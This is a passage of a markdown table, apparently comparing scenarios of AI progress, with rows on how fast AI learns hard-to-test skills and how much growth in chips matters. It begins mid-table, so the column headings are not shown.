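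| Skills that are hard to test | AI learns them as fast as coding | AI learns them a year or two later | People remain necessary |
| Growth in chips | Hardly matters | Adds to the gains from software | Sets the pace |
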